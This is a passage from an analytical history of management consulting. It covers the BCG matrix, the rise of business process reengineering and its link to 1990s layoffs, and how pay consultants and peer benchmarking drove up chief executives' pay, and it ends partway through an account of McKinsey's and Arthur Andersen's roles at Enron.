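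BCG has since narrowed its claims. By 2013 it said that the experience curve still held "particularly in specific industries", whereas Henderson had claimed to find it everywhere. Reeves, Moose and Venema (2014), in *The Growth Share Matrix*, defended the matrix as a tool for managing experiments but conceded that market share had become a less reliable guide to competitive advantage. They calculated that cash cows' share of total profits among listed American companies was 25% lower in 2012 than in 1982. In three quarters of industries, companies also moved between the boxes faster than 20 years earlier, spending less than two years in each on average instead of four. A company that took three years to build up a question mark might find that its market had already stopped growing.

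Managers have not given up the matrix as much as academics have. Madsen cites a 2007 study in which 29% of organisations were using portfolio matrices and another 20% had stopped using them. By then, consultancies had largely stopped promoting them, but textbooks still described them.

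## Business process reengineering and the layoffs of the 1990s

Business process reengineering changed in meaning as it spread, unlike BCG's matrix, which meant much the same thing to everyone who used it. Reengineering dominated executives' thinking for much of the 1990s, according to *Business Process Reengineering* (Balachandran, 1999). Its creators presented it as a way of redesigning work, but within a few years many people took it to mean mass layoffs, and the creators were apologising in public. If a doctrine can change that much, the advisor who launched it may have little control over its effects.

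### Redesigning work from scratch

Michael Hammer, a former computer science professor at MIT, developed business process reengineering in the 1980s with James Champy and Thomas Davenport of the Index Group, a small consultancy. *Revisiting Reengineering*, Art Kleiner's 2000 history of the movement in strategy+business, recounts that Index's researchers collected stories of companies that had reorganised their work, and that Hammer coined the name in 1987.

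Hammer argued in *Reengineering Work* (1990) that companies had gained little from computers because they had used them to speed up procedures designed for paper. Office work passed through several departments, each doing one step, and spent most of its time waiting. One insurer estimated that an application took 22 days to process, but that staff worked on it for 17 minutes. Hammer wanted companies to throw out such procedures and redesign whole processes from scratch, ignoring the boundaries between departments. Hammer and Champy made the idea famous in their 1993 book, *Reengineering the Corporation*.

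Hammer's main example was Ford's accounts payable department, which employed more than 500 people in North America to pay suppliers. Managers expected new computer systems to cut the staff by about 20%. Then they looked at Mazda, where five people did the job. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, they calculated that Ford's department was five times the size it should have been.

Under Ford's old procedure, the purchasing department sent accounts payable a copy of each order, receiving clerks sent a record of what had arrived, and the supplier sent an invoice. Accounts payable paid only if all three matched, and its clerks spent most of their time investigating mismatches. Ford abolished the invoice and had buyers enter each order in a database. The receiving clerk checked deliveries against it and sent back anything the company had not ordered. A computer matched the order to the delivery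 and prepared the cheque.

The table gives Hammer's figures for his two main examples, Ford and the insurer Mutual Benefit Life, which assigned each application to a single case manager.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ford: items to match before payment | 14 | 3 |
| Ford: accounts payable staff | over 500 | 75% fewer where Ford had installed the new process |
| Mutual Benefit Life: people handling an application | up to 19 | usually 1 |
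| Mutual Benefit Life: usual processing time | 5 to 25 days | 2 to 5 days |
| Mutual Benefit Life: fastest processing time | 24 hours | 4 hours |

Ford expected to cut 20% of the jobs even without the redesign, so the redesign accounts for about 55 percentage points of the 75% cut. Reengineering's best-known success was a reduction in staff from the beginning, so later companies did not invent the link between reengineering and job cuts.

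### How far it spread and who profited

Balachandran reports that 69% of American companies in a 1994 survey had some reengineering initiative in place. The survey was by CSC Index, as the Index Group became known after Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC) bought it. PM Network's *Reengineering increases productivity and empowers employees* (1995) reports a figure of 83% from a survey of 100 Fortune 500 companies in the same year.

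Ozcelik (2010), in *Do business process reengineering projects payoff?*, reported a much lower figure. He searched news databases for announcements by 832 large American firms between 1985 and 2000 and found projects at only 93, or 11%. Many companies must have reengineered without announcing it. But an "initiative" could also be almost anything. *A Word on "Reengineering"*, from a management handbook of the time, complained that people used the term for everything from layoffs to buying a computer system. As with quality circles, the surveys may therefore make companies look more alike than they were.

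Reengineering was profitable for its promoters. By November 1993 the book had sold more than 300,000 copies, and companies were paying $2,000 a person for Hammer's seminars, according to the Los Angeles Times' *He's Crusading to Sell Executives on the Gospel of Re-Engineering* (1993). Every book sold seemed to lead to a phone call from a potential client. *Business by Best Seller*, an article from around 1995, described CSC Index as the fastest-growing consultancy in the United States, with revenue of more than $200 million.

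CSC Index soon had competitors. INPUT's *CSC Index* (1994), a bulletin from a market research firm, noted that all the major computer services companies were moving into reengineering. The buyers INPUT (1994) surveyed mentioned Andersen, CSC and Price Waterhouse most often as suppliers. By then Hammer and Champy could not have withdrawn or corrected the doctrine, because their competitors were selling it too.

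Estimates of what companies spent on reengineering vary widely. Kleiner describes a $50 billion consulting industry by 1994. In August of that year, Peter Scott-Morgan of the consultancy Arthur D. Little estimated that American companies were spending $7 billion to $10 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *American Executives Come to Grips With the Down Side of Downsizing* (1994). Kleiner's figure may include other countries and the cost of computer systems.

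### The connection with layoffs

Kleiner writes that executives wanted results they could measure, and that the number of jobs cut was the easiest to measure. Davenport told him that he realised this was happening around 1994, while advising the telephone company Pacific Bell. The company announced that it would lay off 10,000 people through reengineering, although its plans were nowhere near detailed enough to show how many people it would need. A year earlier, Procter & Gamble had used the language of reengineering to announce 13,000 job cuts and 30 plant closures. Hammer called the cuts a byproduct of reengineering and said that otherwise everybody would lose their jobs.

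The figures in the Lean Enterprise Institute's *The Reengineering Is Coming* are very weak evidence of a connection between reengineering and layoffs. Large American firms announced about 600,000 layoffs in 1993, 25% more than the year before, and 18 of the 25 biggest layoffs were at companies pursuing reengineering. But if 69% of companies were reengineering, we would expect about 17 of the 25 to be at such companies even if reengineering had nothing to do with layoffs. If 83% were, we would expect 21. Both percentages come from 1994 surveys, and fewer companies may have been reengineering in 1993, so there could still be a connection.

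The timing also suggests other causes. Fortune 500 companies cut 4.7 million jobs between 1983 and 1993, a quarter of their workforce, according to an estimate in the Los Angeles Times. Hammer published his article in 1990 and the book in 1993, so many of those jobs were gone before most managers had heard of reengineering. He began the article by mentioning a decade or more of downsizing.

By then, computers could do the work of several people, and investors often bid up a company's shares when it announced job cuts. The weak economy of the early 1990s contributed, though companies kept cutting jobs after it recovered. These pressures affected the same companies at the same time, so it is very difficult to say how many layoffs reengineering caused. Rosabeth Moss Kanter of Harvard Business School thought the book had captured a wave rather than caused it.

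Reengineering may have mattered more as a justification for layoffs than as their cause. *The hiatus of re-engineering* (Kippenberger, 1998) described it as having become an excuse for job losses. A chief executive who wanted to dismiss 10,000 people could present the layoffs as a modern management method rather than as a sign that the company was in trouble. Layoffs on this scale do not seem to be a normal result of hiring consultants, since employment at the Belgian companies changed little after their consulting projects.

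### Where the 70% failure rate comes from

Management writers often say that up to 70% of reengineering projects failed. The number comes from Hammer and Champy's 1993 book, which gave an "unscientific estimate" that 50% to 70% of companies "do not achieve the dramatic results they intended". By that standard, Ford would have failed if it had aimed to cut its accounts payable staff by 75% and managed 40%, even though 40% was twice the cut it had first hoped for.

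The number began as a guess about how many companies fell short of their ambitions, but Hammer and others soon used it for different claims. In August 1994 Hammer said that 70% of the corporate cost-cutting he had observed, not just reengineering, had disappointed. A year later he disowned the original estimate and wrote that reengineering had no inherent rate of success or failure, as StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?* recounts. In 2000 Kleiner nevertheless wrote that a series of studies had established that at least 70% of reengineering projects made things worse. He named none of the studies, and his article appeared in a magazine published by Booz & Company, a rival consultancy. Ozcelik later cited that article when stating that nearly 70% of projects had failed. Meanwhile Michael Beer and Nitin Nohria had extended the figure to all organisational change in the *Harvard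 Business Review*, also without evidence.

Hughes, in *Do 70 per cent of all organizational change initiatives really fail?* (2011), examined five publications that gave the 70 per cent figure and found no valid and reliable evidence behind it. People kept repeating it. Hughes (2022), in *Reflections*, complains that the editors of a special issue on failed change cited his earlier article as support for the claim that change tends to fail, and that the journal refused to print a correction. Consultants have a commercial reason to repeat the number, because they can offer to improve a client's chances. The former consultant who runs StrategyU remembers it as part of the standard sales pitch at McKinsey and BCG.

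The lack of evidence for a 70% failure rate does not show that most projects went well. The Los Angeles Times reported that about two thirds of the executives in an Arthur D. Little survey were dissatisfied, while Ozcelik cites an Arthur D. Little survey in which 85% were. In the survey of 100 Fortune 500 companies, 68% reported harm to their workforce, such as greater fear of losing jobs, though many also reported lower costs and higher profits. These are executives' opinions, and an executive who hoped for a transformation might be dissatisfied with a useful improvement.

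### Did the companies do better afterwards?

Ozcelik used company accounts from 1984 to 2004 to compare each firm's performance before, during and after its reengineering project. He controlled for changes that affected all firms in a given year and for each firm's size, computing budget, advertising and market share. Performance did not change detectably during the projects but was better afterwards.

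The size of the improvement is hard to determine from his results because he assumed that it grew with the logarithm of the number of employees. For a firm with 10,000 employees, his estimates imply about 4% more sales from the same workforce and 10% more income from the same assets if he entered the number of employees in full, but only about 1% and 2.4% if he entered it in thousands, as the database he used records it.

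Ozcelik then separated 37 projects limited to a single function, such as managing records, from 56 that affected several departments. The narrow projects preceded significant gains on all three of his measures, while the broad ones preceded no significant gain on any. This conflicts with the advice of Hammer, who had insisted that companies should redesign whole processes across departments and reported that Ford found it futile to reengineer accounts payable alone. But Ozcelik counted general cost-cutting restructuring among the broad projects, so some of them may have been ordinary downsizing labeled as reengineering.

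He warned that his results were correlations. They may also be too favourable, because he started from the 1998 Fortune 1000 list, which leaves out any company that reengineered in 1993 and had collapsed or become too small for it by 1998.

Ozcelik did not test whether companies that cut jobs did better than companies that did not. John Haltiwanger, an economist at the University of Maryland, and his colleagues came closer, using data on 140,000 American factories in the 1980s. Factories where employment fell accounted for 55% of the productivity gains and factories where it grew accounted for 45%, so a factory did not have to shed workers to become more productive. But these shares do not show which group improved faster. If the shrinking factories started with 55% of output, the two groups may have improved at about the same rate. The data also end before Hammer published his article, so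 they are evidence about downsizing, not reengineering.

### The authors' second thoughts

From 1995 Hammer, Champy and Davenport each apologised in print, and according to Kleiner they all admitted that they had forgotten about people. Davenport said he had never imagined that anyone would lose a job because of his ideas, which is surprising given what had happened at Ford. Betke's *From the Dark Side of Productivity, Part 1 of 2* quotes a 1996 interview in which Hammer conceded that he "wasn't smart enough" about the human side and attributed this to his engineering background.

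On other occasions Hammer blamed the people who had used his idea. He told *Time* that the term had been "hijacked, misappropriated and misunderstood", as quoted in Trusted Advisor's *Re-Engineering Michael Hammer's Legacy*. In The Christian Science Monitor's 1995 interview *Hammer-ing Home Reengineering*, he distinguished reengineering, which removes unnecessary work, from downsizing, which removes people and leaves the work as it is. Pacific Bell's announcement fits his complaint. Yet in the same interview he said that companies usually ended up with about half as many managerial jobs after reengineering. Job cuts had always been part of the doctrine, and many companies seem to have kept them but dropped the redesign that was supposed to make them possible.

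Defenders of reengineering also blame poor execution, and they have some evidence. A Citibank executive admitted that the bank used to start designing a new process before properly assessing the problem, and that staff did not always understand the changes. But Hammer had written that companies could not plan reengineering meticulously or carry it out in "small and cautious steps", and had called it "an all-or-nothing proposition", so a company that rushed into a huge project was following his advice. Kleiner, who thought that reengineering had not gone far enough, compared a redesigned company to new software and objected that Hammer's approach left no time to find and fix the errors.

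Even if poor execution caused every failure, a client choosing a method needs to know how it turns out when ordinary managers use it. Companies could have learned this by trying reengineering in one office first, but, as with quality circles, a great many started at about the same time.

### CSC Index after the boom

In April 1994 INPUT called CSC Index a key driver of its parent company's growth. The parent's revenue had risen from $1.3 billion in 1989 to $2.5 billion in 1993. According to Tech Monitor, *Business Week* in August 1995 accused Michael Treacy and Fred Wiersema, who wrote another of the firm's bestsellers, of a scheme to boost their own standing and bring CSC Index new projects. By 2000 Champy was working for another company.

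Government Executive's *Top 40 Management Consulting Firms* (1998) ranked CSC Index 28th, with revenue of $150 million. The list may count only American revenue, so this may not be a steep fall from the firm's earlier figure of more than $200 million. It gives BCG $180 million, while BCG puts its worldwide revenue at over $1 billion by the end of the decade.

Companies continued to use reengineering after its authors began to apologise. In a 1996 survey that Balachandran cites, 60% of companies had undertaken a formal reengineering project in the previous two years, mainly to cut costs. That same year, executives at 1,000 companies rated reengineering poorly in a Bain survey. Some of them were probably still finishing projects they had begun when it was more popular.

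Other consultancies found work correcting the reengineering doctrine and dealing with its consequences. Bain & Company's *The User's Guide to Reengineering* recommended thinking a project through before acting, and praised a client that had cut its staff by 25% instead of the maximum possible. According to BCG, downsizing left many American companies too short-staffed for special projects, so they often relied on consultants.

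Reengineering returned in the following decade in a different form. According to *Reengineering: The Second Time Around*, many large projects now consisted of installing ready-made software that could run almost all of a company's standard processes. Hammer had told each company to start with a clean sheet of paper, but companies that installed the same package as their competitors started with the same design.

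## Pay consultants and the rise in chief executives' pay

Pay consultants raise the question of whether harm can arise even when each client gets reasonable advice. With BCG's matrix and reengineering, the worry was that many clients had received the same bad advice. Pay consultants advise company boards, which must decide every year what to pay the chief executive. *Compensation Benchmarking, Leapfrogs, and the Surge in Executive Pay* (DiPrete, Eirich and Pittinsky, 2010) reports that the median pay of chief executives at listed American companies doubled between 1993 and 2005, from $1.6 million to $3.2 million after inflation, while average pay across American industry rose by 15%.

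### How a board arrives at a figure

Peer benchmarking means setting a figure by reference to a chosen group of other firms. To set a chief executive's pay this way, a committee of the board starts with what the executive earns now. A pay consultant helps it choose a peer group, typically 10 to 15 companies of similar size in the same industry, and finds out what they pay their chief executives. Because these figures are usually a year old, the committee increases them by an escalator, an assumed rate of growth. It then picks a target percentile, such as the median, negotiates with the chief executive and asks the full board to approve the result.

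Boards have a sensible reason to benchmark pay, since a company that pays much less than its competitors may lose its chief executive. But almost no board aims to pay below the median. Faulkender and Yang (2010), in *Inside the black box*, collected the peer groups of 657 large American companies for the financial year after December 2006. Of the 429 that disclosed a target, 98% aimed to pay at least the median of their peers, and about 40% aimed higher.

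McKinsey carried out one of the early pay surveys. General Motors hired the firm's consultant Arch Patton in 1951 to study executive pay in several industries, according to The Billfold's *McKinsey and the CEO-to-worker Pay Gap* (2013). Time reported Patton's finding that top managers' salaries at 41 major companies had risen by 35% between 1939 and 1950, compared with 106% for hourly and white-collar workers. After inflation and tax, executives' purchasing power had fallen by 59%, while workers' had risen by 3%. Steep taxes on high incomes explain much of this difference. Inflation and tax had halved the value of workers' pay, and if they had done the same to executives' pay, executives would have lost about a third of their purchasing power instead of 59%.

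The Billfold says McKinsey helped create the gap between executives' and workers' pay, but the timing makes it hard to blame Patton's survey. *Executive Pay: What Worked?* (Bank, Cheffins and Wells, 2016) found that in the middle decades of the twentieth century, executive pay stayed flat after inflation and fell relative to ordinary employees' pay. Surveys may have had more effect later. By the late 1970s, companies often compared their executives' pay with pay at a list of similar companies. DiPrete and colleagues cite research by Gregory Nagel, who found that pay grew rapidly in the early 1980s even after allowing for performance. He attributed much of the growth to the wider use of surveys and to raises for chief executives who earned less than peers with similar results.

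### Why catching up comes to an end

Suppose ten executives earn $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million, so the mean and median are both $5.5 million. Each year, boards raise the pay of every executive below the median to the median. In the first year, five executives get a raise, and the mean rises to $6.75 million. The median is now $5.75 million, halfway between their pay and the sixth executive's $6 million, so the five get another, smaller raise the next year, and the mean reaches $6.875 million. The raises keep shrinking, and the mean never passes $7 million.

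The table compares this rule with some others, starting from the same ten salaries. It uses the third-highest salary, $8 million, as the 75th percentile.

| What boards do each year | Mean after one year | Mean in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Raise anyone below the median to it | $6.75m | $7m |
| Raise anyone below the 75th percentile to it | $8.3m | $8.3m |
| Raise each executive to the median of the three next best paid | $7.2m | $10m |
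| Raise anyone below 110% of the median to that level | $7.03m | No limit |

Under the first three rules, boards only match what some other executive already earns, so nobody can earn more than $10 million. A higher percentile or a better-paid peer group moves everyone's pay closer to that limit, and then the growth stops. For pay to keep rising, some boards have to do more than match, for instance by adding a margin to the median, as in the last row.

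An escalator can have the same effect. If every committee adds 3% a year on top of inflation because it expects the others to do so, they will all be right, and pay will rise by 43% in real terms over 12 years.

Exceptional raises can also restart the growth, depending on who gets them. Suppose the first rule has run its course, so that six executives earn $6 million each and the other four earn $7 million, $8 million, $9 million and $10 million. If the best paid gets a raise to $11 million, the median doesn't change, so nobody else's pay rises. But if one of the six on $6 million gets a raise to $11 million, the median begins to rise and eventually settles at $7 million. The other five then each earn $1 million more, and the mean goes from $7 million to $8 million. These five executives get half of the total increase, though their boards only kept up with the median, using accurate advice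 about what other companies were paying.

### Flattering peers

*Does the use of peer groups contribute to higher pay* (Bizjak, Lemmon and Naveen, 2008) found that benchmarking chief executives' pay against that of their peers was widespread and had a significant effect on pay. Chief executives who earned less than the median at similar companies got larger raises. The paper concluded that boards used benchmarking to keep their executives, rather than because executives were using their power to enrich themselves. However, American companies did not have to name their peers until a 2006 disclosure rule, so the researchers had to guess most companies' peer groups from size and industry. They therefore could not tell whether boards were choosing highly paid peers to justify raises.

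Faulkender and Yang had the actual lists of peers that boards chose. They matched each chosen peer with the most similar company that the board had left out, taking account of industry, size, prominence and whether executives had moved between the companies. At the median firm, the chosen peers paid their chief executives 10.7% more than their matches did. The gap was 18.9% at firms with small peer groups and 5.7% at firms with large ones, perhaps because it is harder to justify a long list of high-paying peers. The gap was also larger where the chief executive had been in the job longer. At 35% of firms, though, the typical chosen peer paid less than its match.

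The choice of peers seems to affect pay. Faulkender and Yang estimated that a company whose peers paid 1% more paid its own chief executive 0.58% more, after allowing for its size, performance and other characteristics. If the relationship is causal, choosing peers who pay 10.7% more raises a chief executive's pay by about 6%. If every company does the same, each raise also increases the figures that other companies use, but each round of raises is only 58% as large as the one before, so the total effect levels off at about 15%. This is well short of the doubling between 1993 and 2005, and it may be an overestimate, since a board that already pays generously has a reason to choose peers that do too.

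The cost to any one company is small, so few directors would quarrel with a chief executive over it. The median chief executive in the sample earned $6.1 million, and 6% of that is about $365,000, or 0.01% of the median company's sales.

The New York Stock Exchange is an extreme example. Its chairman until 2003, Richard Grasso, became notorious for a $187 million pay package. The exchange's pay committee chose a peer group that included financial companies many times the exchange's size, such as Citigroup, but no other stock exchange. Its consultant, Hewitt, acknowledged that the committee had ignored the usual criteria for choosing peers. The committee could point out that Grasso's predecessor had gone on to run the insurer Aetna, one of the peers, and that his successor came from Citicorp.

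### Executives who jump ahead

DiPrete and colleagues studied the exceptional raises that could keep the process going. They called a chief executive a leapfrogger if his pay rose in one year from below the 70th percentile of his natural peer group to above the 80th. To estimate how far such raises spread, they simulated pay from 1993 to 2005, assuming that each board started from its peers' pay in the previous year, added an escalator and gave its chief executive the rank he had actually held. They then reran the simulation with leapfroggers capped at the 75th percentile, except those who had just taken the job or whose companies' results might justify the raise.

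This limit applied to only about 5% of chief executives a year, but DiPrete and colleagues found that preventing leaps would have removed up to half of the growth in average pay. Without the leaps, average pay would still have risen from about $3 million to nearly $5 million, adjusted for inflation.

The simulation rests on the assumption that boards set pay by rank in a peer group, so it shows how far leaps could have spread, which may be further than they did. Some of the leaps may also have come from the timing of stock options, which many companies did not grant every year. Of the chief executives in the top fifth for total pay, 13% had been in the bottom three fifths a year earlier, compared with 1.5% for salary alone. An executive who received three years' worth of options at once would look like a leapfrogger, but a careful consultant would spread the options over three years before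 using them as a benchmark. Salary and bonus are more regular, and leaps in them also had a considerable effect on average pay in the simulation, though the effect was smaller when the researchers assumed that companies compared themselves with larger ones.

### Did consultants recommend too much?

None of these mechanisms requires the consultant to be biased. Critics suspected that many consultants were, because the largest pay consultancies also sold companies other services, such as advice on pension plans. The board's committee hired the pay consultant, but the chief executive controlled the other contracts, which could be worth more than ten times as much as the pay advice, and a consultant who recommended low pay might lose them.

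In 2007 a congressional committee chaired by Henry Waxman investigated this conflict of interest using confidential data from six consultancies. According to Guerdon Associates' *Remuneration consultants and CEO pay increases*, chief executives' median pay was 67% higher at companies that gave conflicted consultants the most work than at companies that did not use them. But Cadman, Carter and Hillegeist (2010) pointed out in *The Incentives of Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay* that the committee did not allow for company size or other ordinary influences on pay. Size could matter a great deal, since Faulkender and Yang's estimate of how pay varies with sales implies that a company with four times the sales of another would pay about 67% more anyway.

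Cadman and colleagues studied 755 American companies that used pay consultants in 2006. They could not get data on fees, so they relied on three indirect signs of a conflict:

- whether the company said that its consultant did other work for it
- whether the consultant was one that sold other services, unlike the specialists Frederic W. Cook and Pearl Meyer
- whether the company bought a lot of additional services from its auditor, which suggests that it tolerated conflicts of interest.

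None of the three signs was consistently associated with higher pay, but the signs were unreliable, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. When two consultancies let the researchers check some of the signs against actual fees, the correlation was only 0.23 for the first sign and 0.12 for the third.

In *Executive pay and "independent" compensation consultants* (2010), Murphy and Sandino found higher pay where the consultant also sold the company other services. Cadman and colleagues, who did not find this, had cited an earlier draft as agreeing with them, so the result probably depends on how researchers measure the conflict of interest. Murphy and Sandino also found, to their surprise, that American companies paid more when the consultant worked for the board than when it worked for management. If consultants inflated pay mainly to please managers, we would expect the opposite.

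Researchers also disagree about whether hiring a consultant raises pay at all. *Corporate Governance, Compensation Consultants, and CEO Pay Levels* (Armstrong, Ittner and Larcker, 2012) compared 2,110 companies and found no significant difference in pay between those with and without consultants after matching them on how well shareholders could control management. *Compensation Consultants and the Level, Composition, and Complexity of CEO Pay* (Murphy and Sandino, 2020) found that companies with consultants did pay more, even when comparing each company with itself at other times. Murphy and Sandino attributed most of the difference to consultants making pay plans more complex, and found hints that boards added new share schemes on top of old ones. But they also found that companies whose chief executives already had high pay and complex plans were more likely to hire a consultant. For Britain,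 *Do compensation consultants drive up CEO pay* (Conyon and colleagues, 2019) found that the answer depends on the statistical method.

Pay consulting was more concentrated than management consulting. Six consultancies advised 76% of the companies in Cadman and colleagues' sample, so two companies picked at random had a nearly one-in-ten chance of sharing a consultant, about twice the figure for management consulting as a whole. But benchmarking also links companies that use different consultants. If two companies list each other as peers, a raise for one's chief executive will affect the other's benchmark.

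### The 2009 disclosure rule

In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, proposed that companies disclose their pay consultants' fees. That September, representatives of Hewitt, Watson Wyatt, Mercer and Towers Perrin met an SEC commissioner and handed out excerpts from academic papers, according to a memo by Kimpel (2009), *Proxy Disclosure and Solicitation Enhancements*.

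Under the rule, which applied to filings after February 2010, a company that bought more than $120,000 of other services from its pay consultant had to publish the fees for pay advice and for the other work separately. If the consultant advised only on pay, the company did not have to publish the fee.

The largest consultancies adapted quickly by creating separate businesses that dealt only with executive pay, led by the consultancies' former partners, as *New Evidence on Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay*, by Chu, Faasse and Rau, describes. Specialists' share of the market rose from 47% to 62% in 2010 and reached 79% in 2012.

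Chu and colleagues found that companies that moved to specialists paid their chief executives 9.7% more than similar companies that kept a consultant with other services to sell. If the sale of other services had been the main reason for high pay, the companies that moved should have paid less. One explanation is that the companies with most to hide switched to avoid publishing the fees. The researchers adopted a version of this in the published paper, *Do compensation consultants enable higher CEO pay?* (2018). They concluded that the rule had separated companies likely to have used consultants to benefit executives from those likely to have used them to set pay properly, and that some specialists did not protect shareholders. Conyon's *Executive Compensation Consultants and CEO Pay* (2011) had found little sign that companies switched consultants to raise pay, but it came out while companies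 were still moving to specialists, so it could not cover the whole shift.

Chu and colleagues also found that companies that began using a consultant between 2006 and 2012 raised median pay by 7.5% relative to similar companies. Companies whose only consultant worked for the board paid 12.9% less than those whose managers had also hired one. This gap fits the suspicion that managers hire consultants to argue for higher pay, but managers who were already powerful may have been both better paid and more likely to hire their own consultant.

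A specialist still has a reason to please the chief executive, because it wants to be hired again. Chu and colleagues found that a company was less likely to replace its consultant after the chief executive's pay had risen. CPA Practice Advisor describes a study by Jeh-Hyun Cho and colleagues of consultancies that sold several services after 2009. Chief executives' pay was higher at companies that paid the consultancy more for pay advice, but not at those that paid it more for other services. Consultants may have recommended generous pay to keep a well-paid assignment, or large, complicated pay packages may simply take more work to design.

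Chacon, Gordon and Yore (2025), in *Compensation Consultants*, were more favourable, finding that boards tended to dismiss consultants whose recommendations were badly off, especially if the recommendations were too high, and that pay fell after the change. New consultants were less likely to include highly paid executives in the peer group. Boards were less strict where the chief executive was powerful or poorly monitored. These findings may be compatible with those of Chu and colleagues, who looked at all increases in pay. A raise after a good year may please both the board and the chief executive, in which case neither would want to change consultants.

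### Company size and competition for talent

Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier offered a rival explanation in 2008 that doesn't involve consultants. In their model, companies compete for a limited supply of talented executives, and talent is worth more to a larger company. If one candidate would increase a company's value by 0.1% more than the next best, hiring that candidate is worth up to $1 million extra to a $1 billion company and up to $10 million extra to a $10 billion company. If all companies become more valuable, they will bid more for the same people.

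Gabaix and Landier claimed that growth in company size explained the whole rise in chief executives' pay since 1992. DiPrete and colleagues report that when Nagel repeated the analysis with a revised sample, size explained only about half of the rise. Kaplan, in *Executive Compensation and Corporate Governance in the United States*, supports the size explanation by observing that chief executives' pay at large companies, as a proportion of company value, was similar to its level in the late 1970s.

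Benchmarking would also produce a link between pay and size, because boards mostly choose peers of similar size. Evidence on whether companies compete with their chosen peers for executives is more useful. Faulkender and Yang found that, in the previous 14 years, only 1.5% of chosen peers had exchanged a top executive with the company that chose them. But an executive can use a rival's offer to get a raise without accepting it, so companies must compete more than this figure indicates.

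Executive pay in the middle of the century is hard to explain on either account. Bank and colleagues describe the mid-1940s to 1970 as a time of unparalleled success for American business, yet executive pay did not rise with that success, even though Patton had published his survey near the start of the period.

Even in Gabaix and Landier's model, a few companies can raise all chief executives' pay. If a tenth of companies pay their chief executives double, the others have to match them or lose their executives, and pay eventually doubles at every company. DiPrete and colleagues doubt the model's exact figures, which become implausibly large if half of companies do this. But if the model is even roughly right, a board that dismissed its consultant and stopped benchmarking would still have to pay more because of what other boards had done.

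## McKinsey, Arthur Andersen and the fall of Enron

Enron, an energy company in Houston, was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). McKinsey had advised it since the 1980s. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, audited its accounts and also sold it advice. Investigators published many of Andersen's internal papers, so we can see what Andersen knew and said as Enron headed for failure. McKinsey's advice to Enron is much harder to reconstruct.

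### The gas bank

A merger created Enron in 1985. The new company was deep in debt, and deregulation had ended its exclusive rights to its own pipelines. Its chief executive, Kenneth Lay, hired McKinsey to help develop a strategy, as the Journal of Accountancy's *The Rise and Fall of Enron* (2002) recounts.

In 1988 a McKinsey consultant named Jeffrey Skilling began working on the problem with Gerald Bennett, who ran Enron's Houston Pipe Line business. According to O'Reilly's *Gas Marketing*, a chapter from a history of Enron, Bennett had noticed that pipelines operating within a single state were already assembling gas packages for particular customers. Skilling's big idea therefore drew partly on what Enron's own staff had seen.

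The idea was a "gas bank". Gas prices were now free to move, which made it hard to finance a power plant that would burn gas for decades. Enron would buy gas from many producers and sell it to many users, guaranteeing the supply and the price. If it paid producers $2.80 a unit and charged customers $3.00, for example, it would earn $2 million on 10 million units a year. In return it took the risk that a producer would fail to deliver, or that it had promised customers more gas than it had bought.

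Enron set up a unit called Enron Finance Corp. to run the business and hired Skilling to lead it. An employee profile among the Department of Justice's trial exhibits shows that he worked at McKinsey from July 1979 to July 1990 and joined Enron on 1 August. Mattera (2002) writes in *Strategic Errors* that Skilling became Enron's chief executive in 1990, but he did not get that job until February 2001, after more than a decade as an Enron executive.

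The unit soon dominated the market for natural gas contracts, and Enron applied the same model to electricity and then to coal, paper and weather. Dynegy, Duke Energy, El Paso and Williams followed Enron into energy trading in the late 1990s, and by the end of 2000 Enron's profit margins had begun to shrink. These companies could see what Enron was doing and copy it, whether or not they shared its advisor.

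### Selling the power plants

Trading made Enron's earnings swing from quarter to quarter, which threatened its credit rating. Enron also owned expensive power plants that produced low returns and kept debt on its books. Under a strategy called "asset light", it tried to sell these plants, or shares in them, and record the proceeds as earnings.

Enron had trouble finding buyers willing to take on the risk of its assets. A presentation to the board's finance committee in October 2000 described one solution, selling them to affiliated companies that Enron left out of its accounts. About $27 billion of the $60 billion in assets that Enron considered its own were in such companies. The Senate subcommittee describes "asset light" as a strategy Enron developed to satisfy the credit rating agencies. It is unclear how much McKinsey contributed to the strategy.

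McKinsey had an unusually long and close relationship with Enron. It earned at least $100 million from the company over more than a decade, according to The Independent's *McKinsey probed its advisers' work for Enron* (2002). Business Standard, summarising an article by the journalist Malcolm Gladwell, reports 20 projects in total and fees of more than $10 million a year.

A McKinsey director also regularly attended Enron's board meetings. We don't know what the director said there. The Senate subcommittee's account of who normally presented to the board and its committees mentions Enron's managers, Andersen, the law firm Vinson & Elkins and the pay consultancy Towers Perrin, but not McKinsey.

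### The war for talent

McKinsey also held Enron up as an example to other companies. In 2001 its journal, *McKinsey Quarterly*, praised Enron for "attacking and atomizing traditional industry structures". McKinsey's consultants were particularly impressed by how Enron treated its best employees, which fitted the firm's "war for talent" doctrine.

McKinsey's doctrine on talent came from a study it ran in the late 1990s. *The Talent Myth* (Gladwell, 2002) describes how the firm sent out thousands of questionnaires and spent up to three days at each of 18 companies to learn how the top-performing companies differed in hiring and promotion. McKinsey concluded that companies should go to great lengths to attract the most talented people and reward them lavishly. A McKinsey book, *Creative Destruction*, praised Enron for letting young traders commit up to $5 million to a deal without asking senior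 managers, according to The Spectator (2002).

Cause and effect are hard to separate in a study like this. A company whose share price is rising can easily attract ambitious graduates and pay them well, so successful companies may appear to have a talent strategy even if it contributed nothing to their success.

Enron was also a client that McKinsey had helped to design, so its success was not independent evidence for the doctrine, and much of that success turned out to be false. A company that heard about the doctrine from McKinsey and then read about Enron's success could have mistaken these for two separate reasons to adopt it. The doctrine may also have come partly from Enron, because Skilling seems to have been recruiting from the top business schools and paying uncapped bonuses for years before McKinsey began its study.

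Gladwell asked whether Enron might have failed because of its approach to talent. Its rating system could plausibly have contributed. Enron rated employees from 1 to 5 and usually fired those rated 5 within six months, and employees came to believe that only the profits they reported counted. That would be risky in any company, but Enron's accounting made it much riskier.

### Profits that Enron had not yet earned

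Enron used mark-to-market accounting for its energy contracts, recording a contract's estimated value at once and adjusting it as prices changed. Suppose Enron agreed to sell a customer 10 million units of gas a year for ten years at $3.00 a unit, and expected to pay $2.80 a unit for the gas. Ordinary accounting would show a profit of $2 million each year. Under mark-to-market, Enron would immediately record the present value of all ten years' profit, which is $12.3 million if future income is discounted at 10% a year.

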